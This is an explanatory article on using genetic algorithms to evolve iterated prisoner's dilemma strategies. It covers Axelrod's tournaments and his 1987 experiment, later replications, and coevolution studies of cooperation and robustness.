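# Evolving strategies for repeated prisoner's dilemma and trust games with genetic algorithms, and how they compare with hand-designed strategies

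## The games, the strategies and the genetic algorithm

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every one of many rounds. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Economists, biologists and political scientists use the game to study how cooperation can arise between self-interested parties with no authority above them. In the related investment game, or trust game, one player may hand over money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to give back.

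A strategy for a repeated game is a complete rule for what to do after every possible history of play. At first people wrote these rules by hand. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a genetic algorithm to evolve them instead. This search method scores a population of candidates, copies the better ones and varies the copies. Axelrod (1987) wrote in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that nobody had used the method on games before.

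### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two scientists at the RAND Corporation, invented the prisoner's dilemma around 1950. The name came from the mathematician Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain their idea to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* article. In his story, two prisoners each choose between informing on the other, which is defection, and keeping silent, without knowing what the other will do.

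With the conventional payoffs, a player earns the following in one round:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, defines the dilemma by two conditions. The first is T > R > P > S, which makes defection the better reply to either move, since it earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. The second condition is 2R > T + S, here 6 > 5, which ensures that two players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

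Repetition helps cooperation only if the players do not know which round is the last, because otherwise they can reason backward from it. In a game of exactly 200 rounds, a move in round 200 cannot affect any later round, so both players defect. Since both can foresee this, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 199, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Let w be the weight of the next round relative to the present one, which can stand for the probability that there will be a next round. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates gets 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − w). A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation has the higher total whenever w is above 1/2. At w = 0.9, always cooperating gives 30 and always defecting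 gives 14.

Against an opponent who always defects, though, the best reply is to defect every time. Axelrod concluded that when w is high enough, no strategy is best against all opponents. The best strategy, whether evolved or hand-designed, therefore depends on the opponents.

### The classic strategies

A few hand-designed strategies recur in the literature. *Always defect* defects in every round. *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. *Grim*, the permanent retaliator in the calculation above, cooperates until a defection occurs and then defects forever.

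*Pavlov*, also called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates in the first round, then repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. It therefore cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects after all other rounds.

*Generous tit for tat* always cooperates after its opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its opponent defects. An opponent who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3), but loses 3 points in the next if generous tit for tat retaliates. The expected loss is 3(1 − q), so the defection is unprofitable only if q is below 1/3.

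### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs, to learn which strategies do well against those that informed people would actually play. Fourteen did, and he added a fifteenth, RANDOM, that chose its moves by chance. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself in games of 200 moves. Two players who always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two who never did would score 200 each. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport won with tit for tat, the simplest entry, which averaged 504 points per game.

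The top eight entries were all *nice*, Axelrod's term for a strategy that is never the first to defect. (For this tournament he relaxed the definition to allow defections in the last few moves.) The nice entries averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the rest averaged 401. Nice strategies earned close to 600 points against one another, so their order depended on their scores against the other entries.

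He then published the results and invited new entries. He received 62 from six countries, and all the entrants had his analysis of the first round. To remove the last-round problem, he announced that each move would have a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which makes the median game 200 moves long. Tit for tat won again, and nice strategies again did better, taking 14 of the top 15 places and only one of the bottom 15.

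Axelrod credited the two victories to four qualities. Tit for tat is nice, which keeps it out of needless conflict. It is retaliatory, which discourages opponents from exploiting it. It is forgiving, since it retaliates only once for each defection. It is also clear, so opponents can recognise its pattern and adapt. Later accounts often add a fifth quality, the absence of envy, because tit for tat does not try to outscore its opponent.

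Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, gives some reason for caution about reading these as general laws. It would have won the first tournament, but nobody submitted it, although Axelrod had mailed it to prospective entrants as a sample program. The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted it to the second tournament, where it finished twenty-fourth. The field now included entries such as TESTER, which defected on the first move to see what would happen and, if it went unpunished, kept defecting every other move. Tit for two tats never punished TESTER because these defections never came twice in a row.

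In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the score table of the first tournament. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for tat won 11 percent of these two-stage contests, while the original runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, won 30 percent. If one counts games won instead of points, tit for tat comes last, because it can never outscore its opponent in a game. The eight nice programs together won 99.7 percent of the two-stage contests, so the case for niceness held up much better. Tit for tat's first place seems to depend more on the particular entrants and scoring, although it came first again when Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the second tournament from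 the surviving code.

### What one mistake does to tit for tat

The tournament programs never made errors. Real players press the wrong button or misread what the other side did, and theorists call a small chance of this *noise*. Tit for tat copes with it badly. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, have cooperated for nine rounds and A then defects by accident:

| Round | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
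|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | **D** | C | D | C |
| B | C | C | D | C | D |

In round 11, B copies A's mistaken defection from round 10, while A copies B's cooperation. In round 12, A defects and B cooperates, and they keep alternating unless another mistake happens. Each player now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

A second mistake ends the alternation. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both players go back to cooperating. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects, each then copies the other's defection until another error occurs. The two cases are equally likely. Over a very long game with rare errors, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

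Deliberate defections had a very similar effect in the first tournament. An entry called JOSS played tit for tat but defected 10 percent of the time after the opponent had cooperated. Against tit for tat, its first such defection came on move 6 and started the alternation. A second, on move 25, led both players to defect for the rest of the game. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236, though each could have scored 600.

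Some other strategies recover, though with some loss. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) describes how two Pavlov players both defect once after a single accidental defection, then both cooperate again. Two generous tit-for-tat players with q = 1/3 need three rounds on average to stop alternating defections, and Grim never recovers.

Generous tit for tat does worse than tit for tat against a player who always defects. Tit for tat loses one round and then holds the defector to 1 point a round, while the generous version with q = 1/3 lets the defector earn about 2.3. Pavlov does even worse. It cooperates every second round, so it averages half a point and the defector averages 3, the same as two Pavlov players each earn when they meet. That tie may be one reason why assessments of Pavlov differ so much. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*,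 found that it was not robust. They preferred generous tit for tat among players who had not adapted to noise, and a "contrite" tit for tat, which accepts punishment for its own mistakes without retaliating, among those who had. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) instead credits Pavlov with resisting invasion by defectors and exploiting players who cooperate unconditionally.

### Counting strategies by their memory

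A *memory-n strategy* is one whose move depends only on the last n rounds. Tit for tat, Grim and Pavlov all have memory one. A single round has four possible outcomes, which one can write with the player's own move first: CC, CD, DC and DD. CD, for example, means that the player cooperated and the opponent defected. A deterministic memory-one strategy is then a list of four replies, one for each outcome, plus an opening move:

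| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit for tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim | C | C | D | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | C | D | D | C |

Generous tit for tat fits the same scheme if the entries after CD and DD become probabilities.

The number of such lists grows extremely fast with memory length. With a memory of n rounds there are 4ⁿ possible histories and two possible replies to each, so there are 2 to the power 4ⁿ deterministic strategies, ignoring opening moves. That makes 16 strategies for one round, 65,536 for two and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for three. Nobody can try all the three-round strategies one by one, which is the practical reason for using a search method.

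Some of these lists produce the same play, however. *Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games* (2014) counts 32 memory-one strategies once the opening move is included, and drops seven as effectively duplicates. For example, a strategy that opens with D and replies D after both DC and DD never cooperates. It never meets the outcomes CC and CD, so its replies to them don't affect its play. Four of the 32 lists therefore always defect without noise. With noise, they would play differently, because an accidental cooperation would bring the unused replies into use.

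### Strategies as small machines

Some researchers write a strategy as a *finite automaton*, or finite state machine, instead of a list. An automaton has a few internal states. Each state has a move, a next state if the opponent cooperates, and a next state if the opponent defects.

Tit for tat needs two states, one that plays C and one that plays D, and it starts in the C state. From either state, it moves to the C state if the opponent cooperates and to the D state if the opponent defects. Grim differs in only one transition, staying in the D state even if the opponent cooperates, so it never forgives a defection.

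The two notations can represent some of the same strategies, but they are not equivalent. For example, a three-state automaton can tolerate one defection and defect forever after the second, however far apart the two come. No memory-n strategy can do this, because after enough rounds of cooperation the first defection drops out of the record, and the strategy cannot distinguish the second from a first.

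### The genetic algorithm, step by step

Each row of the table above can be written as a string of five letters, with the opening move before the semicolon. Tit for tat is C;C,D,C,D and Pavlov is C;C,D,D,C. In a genetic algorithm, this string is the strategy's *chromosome* and each letter is a gene. The examples here have only five genes to keep them readable, whereas Axelrod's strings had 70.

The algorithm starts with a population of random strings. Each one plays its games, and its average score becomes its *fitness*. *Selection* then gives strings with higher fitness more offspring. In Axelrod's version, a strategy that scored at the population average got one mating, a strategy one standard deviation above it got two, and a strategy one standard deviation below it got none. The program then paired the chosen strategies at random, and each mating produced two children, which kept the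 population at a constant size.

The children differ from their parents through two operations. *Crossover* cuts both parents' strings at the same place and swaps the ends. Suppose tit for tat and Pavlov mate, and the cut falls just before the last gene:

| | First four genes | Last gene | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | C;C,D,C (from tit for tat) | C (from Pavlov) | C;C,D,C,C |
| Child 2 | C;C,D,D (from Pavlov) | D (from tit for tat) | C;C,D,D,D |

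The second child is Grim, which never forgives, although both parents do. The first, which Neill lists as Firm but Fair, is more forgiving and defects only after cooperating with a defector. Because the parents' first three genes are identical, a cut anywhere else would have reproduced tit for tat and Pavlov.

*Mutation* flips a gene at random, with a low probability. If it flips the first gene of tit for tat, the result is D;C,D,C,D, which defects on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move as before. If every string in a population has a D in the same position, mutation can bring back the C but crossover cannot, because it only recombines existing genes.

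The children replace their parents, play their own games, and the cycle repeats, usually for dozens or hundreds of generations.

A small worked case shows selection at work. Let the two parents and their two children form a population, and let each play ten rounds against always defect and ten against the mutant that opens with D. (None of these strategies can count rounds, so the fixed length does no harm.)

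| Strategy | Against always defect | Against the mutant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Firm but Fair | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Pavlov | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Grim | 9 | 13 | 22 |

The mean score is 27.25 and the standard deviation is about 5. Under Axelrod's rule, tit for tat should get roughly 2.4 matings, Firm but Fair 1.6, Pavlov 0.1 and Grim none, so Grim leaves no offspring in the next generation. The program has to convert these figures to whole numbers.

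### Fixed and changing opponents

Grim comes last only because of the two opponents, and it would come first against a single player who tosses a coin for every move. Over ten rounds against that player, Grim can expect about 27 points, because it soon stops cooperating with an opponent who never responds to its moves. Tit for tat and Pavlov can each expect just under 22.

In a *fixed environment*, the opponents stay the same from one generation to the next. A given string therefore always has the same expected score, and the best strategy does not change as the population evolves. The algorithm can find and exploit weaknesses peculiar to those opponents, because they do not evolve in response. The strategies it produces may be too specialised, playing very well against these opponents but poorly against others.

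Under *coevolution* the members of the population are one another's opponents, so the same string can do well in one generation and badly in the next. Axelrod described adaptation under these conditions as taking place "in the face of a moving target". For example, suppose that in a population of twenty, some players use tit for tat, the rest always defect, and everyone plays ten rounds against everyone else. If two players use tit for tat, they score 192 points each and the defectors score 198, so selection favours defection. If three use it, they score 213 each and the defectors score 202, so selection favours tit for tat.

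He had already simulated a simpler form of this with the entries to his second tournament, running further rounds in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank with its score. There was no mutation, so no new strategies could appear. An entry called HARRINGTON had finished eighth by exploiting weaker programs, and was the only strategy in the top fifteen that was not nice. For about two hundred generations its share rose alongside tit for tat's. But the programs it exploited were dying out, so its score fell, and by the thousandth generation it had disappeared too.

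## Axelrod's 1987 experiment: evolving against eight tournament entries

In 1987 Axelrod started from random strategies and used a genetic algorithm to improve them against a fixed set of eight entries from his second tournament. Tit for tat, a hand-designed strategy, had won that tournament, so its score against the same eight entries was his benchmark for the evolved strategies.

### A strategy in seventy genes

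Each strategy chose its move based on the last three rounds. Its chromosome had one gene, either C or D, for each of the 4³ = 64 possible histories.

A game starts with no history to look up, so six more genes specify imaginary moves by both players for the three rounds before the first. Real rounds replace these one at a time, and from the fourth round on the strategy uses only real moves.

Seventy genes with two possible letters each allow 2⁷⁰ strings, or about 1.2 × 10²¹, far too many to try one by one.

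To read a gene, one has to know which history it stands for. Axelrod labelled each round by the player's payoff: R, P, T (only the player defects) or S (only the opponent does). He wrote the oldest round first, so RRS means two rounds of mutual cooperation and then a defection by the opponent. A convenient numbering comes from Benilov (2006), in *The Application of the Genetic Algorithm to Game Theory*, a master's thesis that rebuilt the experiment. Count R as 0, T as 1, S as 2 and P as 3. Then:

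gene number = 7 + 16 × (latest round) + 4 × (round before that) + (oldest round)

For RRS this gives 7 + 16 × 2 = 39, so a D at position 39 means the player defects after the opponent's unprovoked defection. For PPP, three mutual defections in a row, it gives 7 + 48 + 12 + 3 = 70, the last gene on the string.

In this numbering, genes 7 to 38 cover all the histories in which the opponent cooperated in the latest round, and genes 39 to 70 cover all those in which it defected, so tit for tat has 32 Cs followed by 32 Ds in these positions. Its sixth gene, the opponent's last imaginary move, has to be C so that it opens by cooperating. The other five imaginary moves make no difference, so at least 32 of the possible strings play tit for tat.

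This form leaves out many strategies that people had submitted, because a 70-gene strategy cannot choose at random or keep a tally over the whole game. CHAMPION, which finished second, kept track of how often its opponent had cooperated since the first move. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, a widely used introduction to the method, is therefore mistaken in stating that the tournament programs also remembered only three rounds.

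### The eight opponents

Axelrod did not need all the tournament entries as opponents, because he had found that a program's scores against just eight of them predicted its average score against the whole field. These eight scores accounted for 98 percent of the variance in the tournament results. Benilov lists the entries and the weight that each one had in the fitness score:

| Entry | Submitted by | Weight |
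|---|---|---|
| Revised State Transition | J. Pinckley | 0.157 |
| Tit for tat with a check for RANDOM | J. Graaskamp and K. Katzen | 0.151 |
| DISCOVERER | R. Adams | 0.119 |
| TRANQUILIZER | C. Feathers | 0.088 |
| ADJUSTER | S. Feld | 0.058 |
| SLOW-NEVER | R. Falk and J. Langsted | 0.049 |
| TESTER | D. Gladstein | 0.049 |
| FINK | R. Hufford | 0.046 |

They were not the best eight entries. Graaskamp and Katzen's program had finished sixth, but TESTER had finished forty-sixth.

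A strategy's fitness is the weighted sum of its points against each entry, plus a constant of 110.55. Two players who cooperate for a whole game of 151 moves earn 453 points each. The weights add up to only about 0.716, so a strategy that earned 453 points against all eight entries would have a fitness of about 435. Tit for tat scored 428.

In his 1980 report on the tournament, Axelrod used an earlier version of the formula with only five representatives, all those in the table except ADJUSTER, SLOW-NEVER and FINK. These five accounted for 97.9 percent of the variance. When Knight and colleagues reran the tournament in 2025, they refitted the formula with the same five and got 95.7 percent. They also found that adding more representatives improved the prediction only slightly.

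These percentages describe how well the formula works for programs that people wrote. An evolved strategy might play in a way that no entrant's program did, and the formula could then estimate its tournament score poorly. For example, if it finds a trick that works only against DISCOVERER, its fitness will rise as if the trick also worked against the other entries that DISCOVERER represents. A fitness of 450 therefore does not guarantee an average of 450 in the full tournament.

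Benilov also cites Nachbar's 1988 objection that the entrants had all read the results of the first tournament, so even the full field may have been a poor sample of possible strategies.

### The runs

Each population had twenty strategies, which began as random strings. Every strategy played one game of 151 moves, the average length of a tournament game, against each of the eight entries. The fixed length again does no harm, because a strategy with a three-round memory cannot keep track of the round number up to 151.

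Higher-scoring strategies then got more matings, under the rule described earlier. Each child's chromosome had on average one crossover and half a mutation, so about two children in five carried at least one mutated gene. Axelrod carried out 40 runs of 50 generations each under identical conditions to see how much the results varied. In each run, the algorithm scored at most 1,000 of the 10²¹ possible strings.

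### What usually evolved

In most runs of this small search, the median member of the evolved population did about as well as tit for tat, the tournament winner. Axelrod reported that the evolved strategies made the same choice as tit for tat would have made 95 percent of the time. They achieved almost complete mutual cooperation with seven of the eight entries. Like tit for tat, they did poorly against ADJUSTER, which changes its rate of defection to try to exploit its opponent.

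He also found five genes that had the same letter in the vast majority of individuals, and gave each of these patterns a name:

| Pattern | Last three rounds | Next move | Gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't rock the boat | RRR | C | 7 |
| Be provocable | RRS | D | 39 |
| Accept an apology | TSR | C | 16 |
| Forget | SRR | C | 9 |
| Accept a rut | PPP | D | 70 |

Tit for tat matches all five patterns, and so does Grim if it is written as a rule that cooperates only after mutual cooperation. The two differ in what they do after defecting against a cooperator. Genes 23 to 38 cover that situation, and none of the five patterns involves those genes. The patterns therefore do not show whether an evolved strategy stops punishing an opponent who has returned to cooperation.

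The 95 percent figure has a similar limitation. If the evolved strategies cooperated almost always with seven of the eight entries, most of their moves probably came after mutual cooperation, when Grim and Pavlov also cooperate. Better evidence that the evolved strategies resembled tit for tat is that they did about as well as it did against each of the eight entries.

### The runs that beat tit for tat

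In 11 of the 40 runs, the median strategy scored at least 450, which Axelrod defined as substantially better than tit for tat. Unbroken cooperation with all eight entries scores only about 435, so a strategy had to exploit at least one of them to reach 450.

These strategies exploited one of the eight entries, which meant somewhat less cooperation with two others. A rough calculation shows how this can still raise fitness. Against an opponent that never retaliates, defecting every second round earns an average of 4 points a round instead of 3, or 151 more points over the game. If that opponent has a weight of 0.12, fitness rises by about 18 points, from 435 to 453, which can offset small losses against other entries.

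To do this, the evolved strategies broke the rule of being nice, which had separated the good entries from the bad ones in both tournaments. They always defected on the first move and sometimes on the second, then adjusted their play to the opponent's response. With most of the entries that could not be exploited, they went back to cooperating, which Axelrod described as apologising. He noted that none of the submitted programs could identify the exploitable entry, take advantage of it and still stay out of trouble with the rest.

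For example, suppose the six opening genes are CCCCCD, so the imaginary history is RRS. Gene 39 then decides the opening move, and if it is D, the player defects. If the opponent opens with C, the history becomes RST and gene 31 decides the second move. If gene 31 is C, the player cooperates.

By now the opponent has had a chance to react to the first defection. If it retaliated, the history is STS and gene 45 applies. If it did not, the history is STR and gene 13 applies. With a C at gene 45 and a D at gene 13, the player cooperates with opponents that retaliated and defects again against those that didn't.

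Against tit for tat, this opening earns the player 5 points and then 0, where cooperation would have earned 3 and 3. Both sides cooperate from the third round on. The histories that follow are TSR, SRR and RRR, and their genes are three of the five in the table above. If all three are C, the player keeps cooperating and finishes with 452 points, one fewer than it would get by cooperating throughout.

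### Specialists

Axelrod wrote that it would be inaccurate to call these strategies better than tit for tat, because they had only been shown to do better against eight particular opponents in fixed proportions. He expected them to do worse in other environments, though he did not report a test of this. He also pointed out that if the proportions could change, the strategies would undermine their own success, because the entry they exploited would score badly and become rarer. HARRINGTON had declined this way in his earlier simulation.

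The comparison with the human entrants is also uneven. Each entrant submitted one program without knowing which opponents it would meet. The algorithm could score up to 1,000 strings in a run, always against the same eight opponents later used to judge the result. The 11 runs show that a search can beat a good general rule when the opponents are known and do not change. Whether the strategies it finds are good in general depends partly on how varied those opponents are. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes strategies trained against more than 170 opponents.

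### Two parents or one

Axelrod then ran the experiment another 40 times without crossover, so that each child had a single parent and differed from it only by mutation. Most of these populations also evolved strategies about as good as tit for tat, but the median passed 450 in only 5 of the 40 runs, compared with 11 when children had two parents. He concluded that sexual reproduction helps the search.

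Crossover might help because a strategy that exploits one opponent without losing the others' cooperation needs several suitable genes at once. A child can inherit some of these genes from each parent, whereas without crossover they all have to arise in a single line of descent.

The statistical evidence is fairly weak, though. Axelrod used a one-tailed chi-squared test, which counts only differences in the direction he expected, and the result was significant at the 5 percent level. Recomputing the test from his figures gives a p-value of about 0.047. A two-tailed test gives about 0.09, which is not significant at that level.

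*The Genetic Algorithm and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a student paper by Hosp (2004), offers some indirect support. It used the same 70 genes in populations of 200 strategies that played one another. These populations evolved reciprocal cooperation without mutation at almost any crossover rate, but without crossover they did so only within a narrow range of mutation rates. Hosp measured how much the populations cooperated, not whether they could outscore tit for tat against fixed opponents.

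### Accidents and early commitments

Axelrod repeated the run 40 times, so he could also see which features of the evolved strategies were adaptations and which were accidents. Some genes had the same letter throughout one population and the opposite letter throughout another. If a history hardly ever comes up, the gene for it has almost no effect on fitness. It can still spread through a population by what biologists call hitch-hiking, if the population's few ancestors happened to carry it alongside useful genes.

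Other histories can never occur because the strategy's own moves rule them out, as with the unused replies of the memory-one strategies that always defect. For these reasons, we can't assume that every letter in an evolved string is there because it helped.

The six genes for the imaginary history affected play and usually became fixed early within each population, but different populations settled on different histories. Axelrod's explanation was that the content of the history hardly mattered as long as it stayed the same, because the other genes could then adapt to it.

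In the invented example, changing the opening genes from CCCCCD to CCCCCC would make the player take its opening move from gene 7 instead of gene 39, and it would begin by cooperating. The genes that handled the response to an opening defection would no longer serve that purpose. The longer a population evolves with one imaginary history, the more its other genes depend on that history, and the harder it becomes to change.

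The same kind of commitment explains why most runs stopped at reciprocity. In a population that already plays tit for tat, a mutation might turn one strategy's sixth gene from C to D. That strategy now defects first and otherwise plays as before. When it meets another reciprocating player, the two alternate defections for the rest of the game, and the mutant earns 380 points instead of 453.

The mutant would do much better, scoring 452 points, if gene 45 also changed from D to C. It would need another change, at gene 13, to gain anything from opponents that fail to retaliate. A strategy with only the first change does badly and probably leaves few offspring, so the others have little time to appear. Reciprocity is a local optimum because small changes make the strategy worse, although a larger set of changes would make it better.

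Axelrod had not expected evolution to do much better than tit for tat, and he learned otherwise only because he did so many runs. A single run would have had a 29 in 40 chance of staying at or near tit for tat's score. He remarked that in nature there may be only one gene pool to observe, and then nobody would know that something better was possible.

He also noted that if nearly all the offspring came from the best individuals, the next generation would score higher, but the population would soon lose the variety that later improvements depend on. His rule gave moderately successful strategies some matings too, which slightly reduced short-run gains.

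### Repeating the experiment

The online archive of Axelrod's programs does not include the code for his genetic algorithm, according to *Evolving New Strategies* (University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems, 1996). Researchers who want to repeat the experiment therefore have to reconstruct it from the published description.

Benilov wrote a new version in Java. He got the Fortran code for the eight entries from Professor Marks, who had revisited the experiment in 1989, and translated it by hand. To check the translation, he calculated the fitness of three simple strategies and compared the results with those that Marks had published:

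| Strategy | Marks | Benilov |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 319.8 | 319.4 |
| Always cooperate | 398.5 | 347.6 |
| Tit for tat | 427.2 | 378.4 |

Always defect scored the same as in the original and the strategies ranked in the same order, but the other two scored about 50 points too low. Marks's figure for tit for tat agrees with Axelrod's 428, so the error is almost certainly in the translation, and Benilov thought he had probably made mistakes in it. Unbroken cooperation scores about 435, so tit for tat lost only 7 points to imperfect cooperation in the original and about 57 in the translation. Some of the translated programs presumably defected against it much more often than the originals did.

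Benilov then carried out 40 runs of 50 generations and 10 runs of 100. The best strategies in the final generations showed many of the five patterns and came closer to Axelrod's results than the median strategies did. But no run produced a median strategy that beat tit for tat by 5 percent, the margin that Axelrod's threshold of 450 represents.

If the true rate were 11 in 40, the chance of seeing no such run in 40 attempts would be about three in a million, so bad luck cannot explain this. Something in the set-up must have been different, and the faulty opponents are the obvious candidate.

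Selection rules also differ. Axelrod's rule gave almost no matings to a strategy almost one standard deviation below the average. Benilov describes a rule that selects every strategy within one standard deviation of the average once, which puts less pressure on the weaker half of the population. Hosp attributes this second rule to Axelrod.

Benilov's runs therefore give some support to the finding that strategies resembling tit for tat evolve against these opponents, although he judged resemblance by the five patterns, which Grim would also pass. We can't tell from them whether 11 in 40 is a typical rate for the more successful kind.

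A better test is now possible, because Knight and colleagues have made the original Fortran programs usable from Python without rewriting them. Hosp avoided the problem of the missing opponents by recreating only the half of Axelrod's study in which members of the population played one another.

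## Populations that play against themselves

In the other half of his 1987 study, Axelrod dropped the eight tournament entries. Instead, each of the twenty strategies in a population played the other nineteen in games of 151 moves. He kept the 70-gene chromosomes, the mating rule and the random starting strings. He did ten runs and plotted one he considered typical.

At first the populations became less cooperative. Random strings do not respond consistently to an opponent, so a player loses little by defecting against them. Against an opponent that cooperates or defects at random with equal probability, always defecting earns an average of 3 points a move and always cooperating earns 1.5. Selection therefore favoured strategies that defected often. As these strategies increasingly played each other, scores fell towards the 1 point a move that mutual defection earns.

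After ten or twenty generations the trend reversed. Some strategies had evolved that reciprocated cooperation. They did very well with each other, and defectors could not exploit them for long, so they spread and the average score rose.

### Why two reciprocators are enough

The arithmetic is easiest if every player uses either tit for tat or always defect. In a game of 151 moves, two tit-for-tat players earn 453 points each and two defectors earn 151 each. When tit for tat meets a defector, it loses the first move and then defects too, so it earns 150 points and the defector earns 155. In a population of twenty, the totals are:

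| Tit-for-tat players | Score of each | Score of each defector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,850 | 2,873 |
| 2 | 3,153 | 2,877 |
| 5 | 4,062 | 2,889 |
| 10 | 5,577 | 2,909 |

A lone reciprocator earns 150 points from each of nineteen defectors and scores slightly less than they do. Two reciprocators outscore the defectors, since each gets 453 points from the other and 150 from each of the eighteen defectors. Every further reciprocator widens their lead by 299 points. In the earlier example with games of ten moves, reciprocators came out ahead only when there were three of them, because they had less time to earn back what they lost to defectors on the first move.

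Axelrod's mating rule magnifies these differences. When eighteen of the twenty players are identical, the standard deviation is small, and the two reciprocators score three standard deviations above the average. Each gets four matings, so they fill 8 of the 20 parental places. The lone reciprocator scores less than 1 percent below the defectors, but that puts it more than four standard deviations below the average, so it gets no matings. Reciprocity therefore probably has to become established while the population is still varied, when a small deficit does not put a player at the bottom.

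Mating with defectors does surprisingly little harm. If a tit-for-tat string whose imaginary history is all cooperation mates with a string of 70 Ds, and the genes are in Benilov's order, 63 of the 69 possible single cuts produce one child that scores exactly what tit for tat would against either parent. These cuts fall anywhere after gene 7, so the child inherits the cooperative history and the C that follows three rounds of mutual cooperation. It also retaliates, because both parents have only Ds from gene 39 onwards. It may be less forgiving than tit for tat towards other strategies.

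### Why niceness does not last by itself

*The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness"* (Hourigan and Eck) reports the same fall and recovery with a different kind of chromosome. The players were finite automata with twenty states, whose moves and transitions were random at the start. Each population had 100 automata, and every pair played 100 rounds in each generation. On average over 100 runs, mutual cooperation fell during the first 50 generations and then rose to a plateau of about 450,000 of the 495,000 rounds per generation, or about 91 percent.

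They then checked whether each automaton was nice. In Axelrod's simulation with the tournament entries, nice strategies had taken over, which suggested that niceness would last. But in a run of 5,000 generations, the nice share of the population kept moving between nearly 0 and nearly 100 percent.

Their explanation is that selection does not act on niceness itself. When everybody is nice, nobody defects, so the genes for responding to a defection are never used, and a player that would retaliate earns as much as one that would not. Mutations in these genes can then spread by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. Hourigan and Eck measured this drift with what they called an IQ test, which gave an automaton points for answering a sudden defection with a defection. When almost all the players were nice, the average IQ wandered up and down.

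Suppose one player always defects, and each of the other 99 either plays tit for tat or cooperates unconditionally. In games of 100 rounds, the defector earns 500 points from each unconditional cooperator and 104 from each tit-for-tat player. It has the highest score in the population if at least 49 of the 99 cooperate unconditionally, and the lowest if fewer do.

Hourigan and Eck turned 15 percent of the population into permanent defectors in every generation to keep the retaliators at an advantage. By the same arithmetic, tit for tat would earn 26,685 points and unconditional cooperation 25,200, a lead of about 6 percent. In their run, niceness reached its maximum possible level of 85 percent at about generation 1,685 and stayed there.

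In some other runs with the forced defectors, niceness stayed at zero. The two researchers suspected that these populations had no cooperative genes for selection to act on, so they arranged twelve populations in a ring and let players migrate between neighbours. One population became stably nice by generation 80, and stable niceness then spread around the ring in both directions, reaching the last population at generation 800. Without migration, some populations never became nice. Each arrangement ran only once, but the order in which the populations changed is good evidence that migrants were responsible.

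### Meeting opponents from outside

Darwen and Yao (1995), in *On evolving robust strategies for iterated prisoner's dilemma*, asked which conditions produce the best strategies and whether these do well only within their own population. They found that populations had nearly always converged by about generation 250. By then the *bias*, the average share of members with the most common letter at each gene position, had settled at 85 percent. Cooperation almost always became dominant. The search worked best when the starting population included a small number of expert-designed strategies, because adding many removed the variety it needed.

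The cooperative populations were often not robust. In some of them, a strategy that would defect first arose among naive cooperators and exploited them, and the average score dropped suddenly. The score recovered when less naive cooperators emerged that did well against the exploiters. Kristian Lindgren saw similar collapses in 1991 in populations of strategies whose memory could grow.

Darwen and Yao's remedy was to make every member also play a strong extra strategy that did not evolve. The resulting strategies did better against this opponent and also against opponents they had never played. The extra player probably works much as the forced defectors do in Hourigan and Eck's populations, by testing replies that members of a cooperative population would not otherwise use.

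They later tried keeping several kinds of specialist in the same population. *Automatic modularization by speciation* used fitness sharing, which lowers an individual's reward when many others do well in the same way, and a "gating" algorithm that drew on the whole population's expertise instead of one individual's. According to *Speciation as automatic categorical modularization* (1997), the combined system outperformed tit for tat against opponents it had not seen before.

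In *Generalization and Diversity in Co-evolutionary Learning*, Chong, Tiňo and Yao tested whether more diverse populations evolve more robust strategies. They played evolved strategies against 100,000 randomly drawn ones in a game with four levels of cooperation, which has about 17 billion memory-one strategies. Several methods of maintaining diversity, including higher mutation rates and fitness sharing, did not necessarily improve performance against these opponents. Diversity helped when the population split into specialists and there was a way to choose the right specialist often enough.

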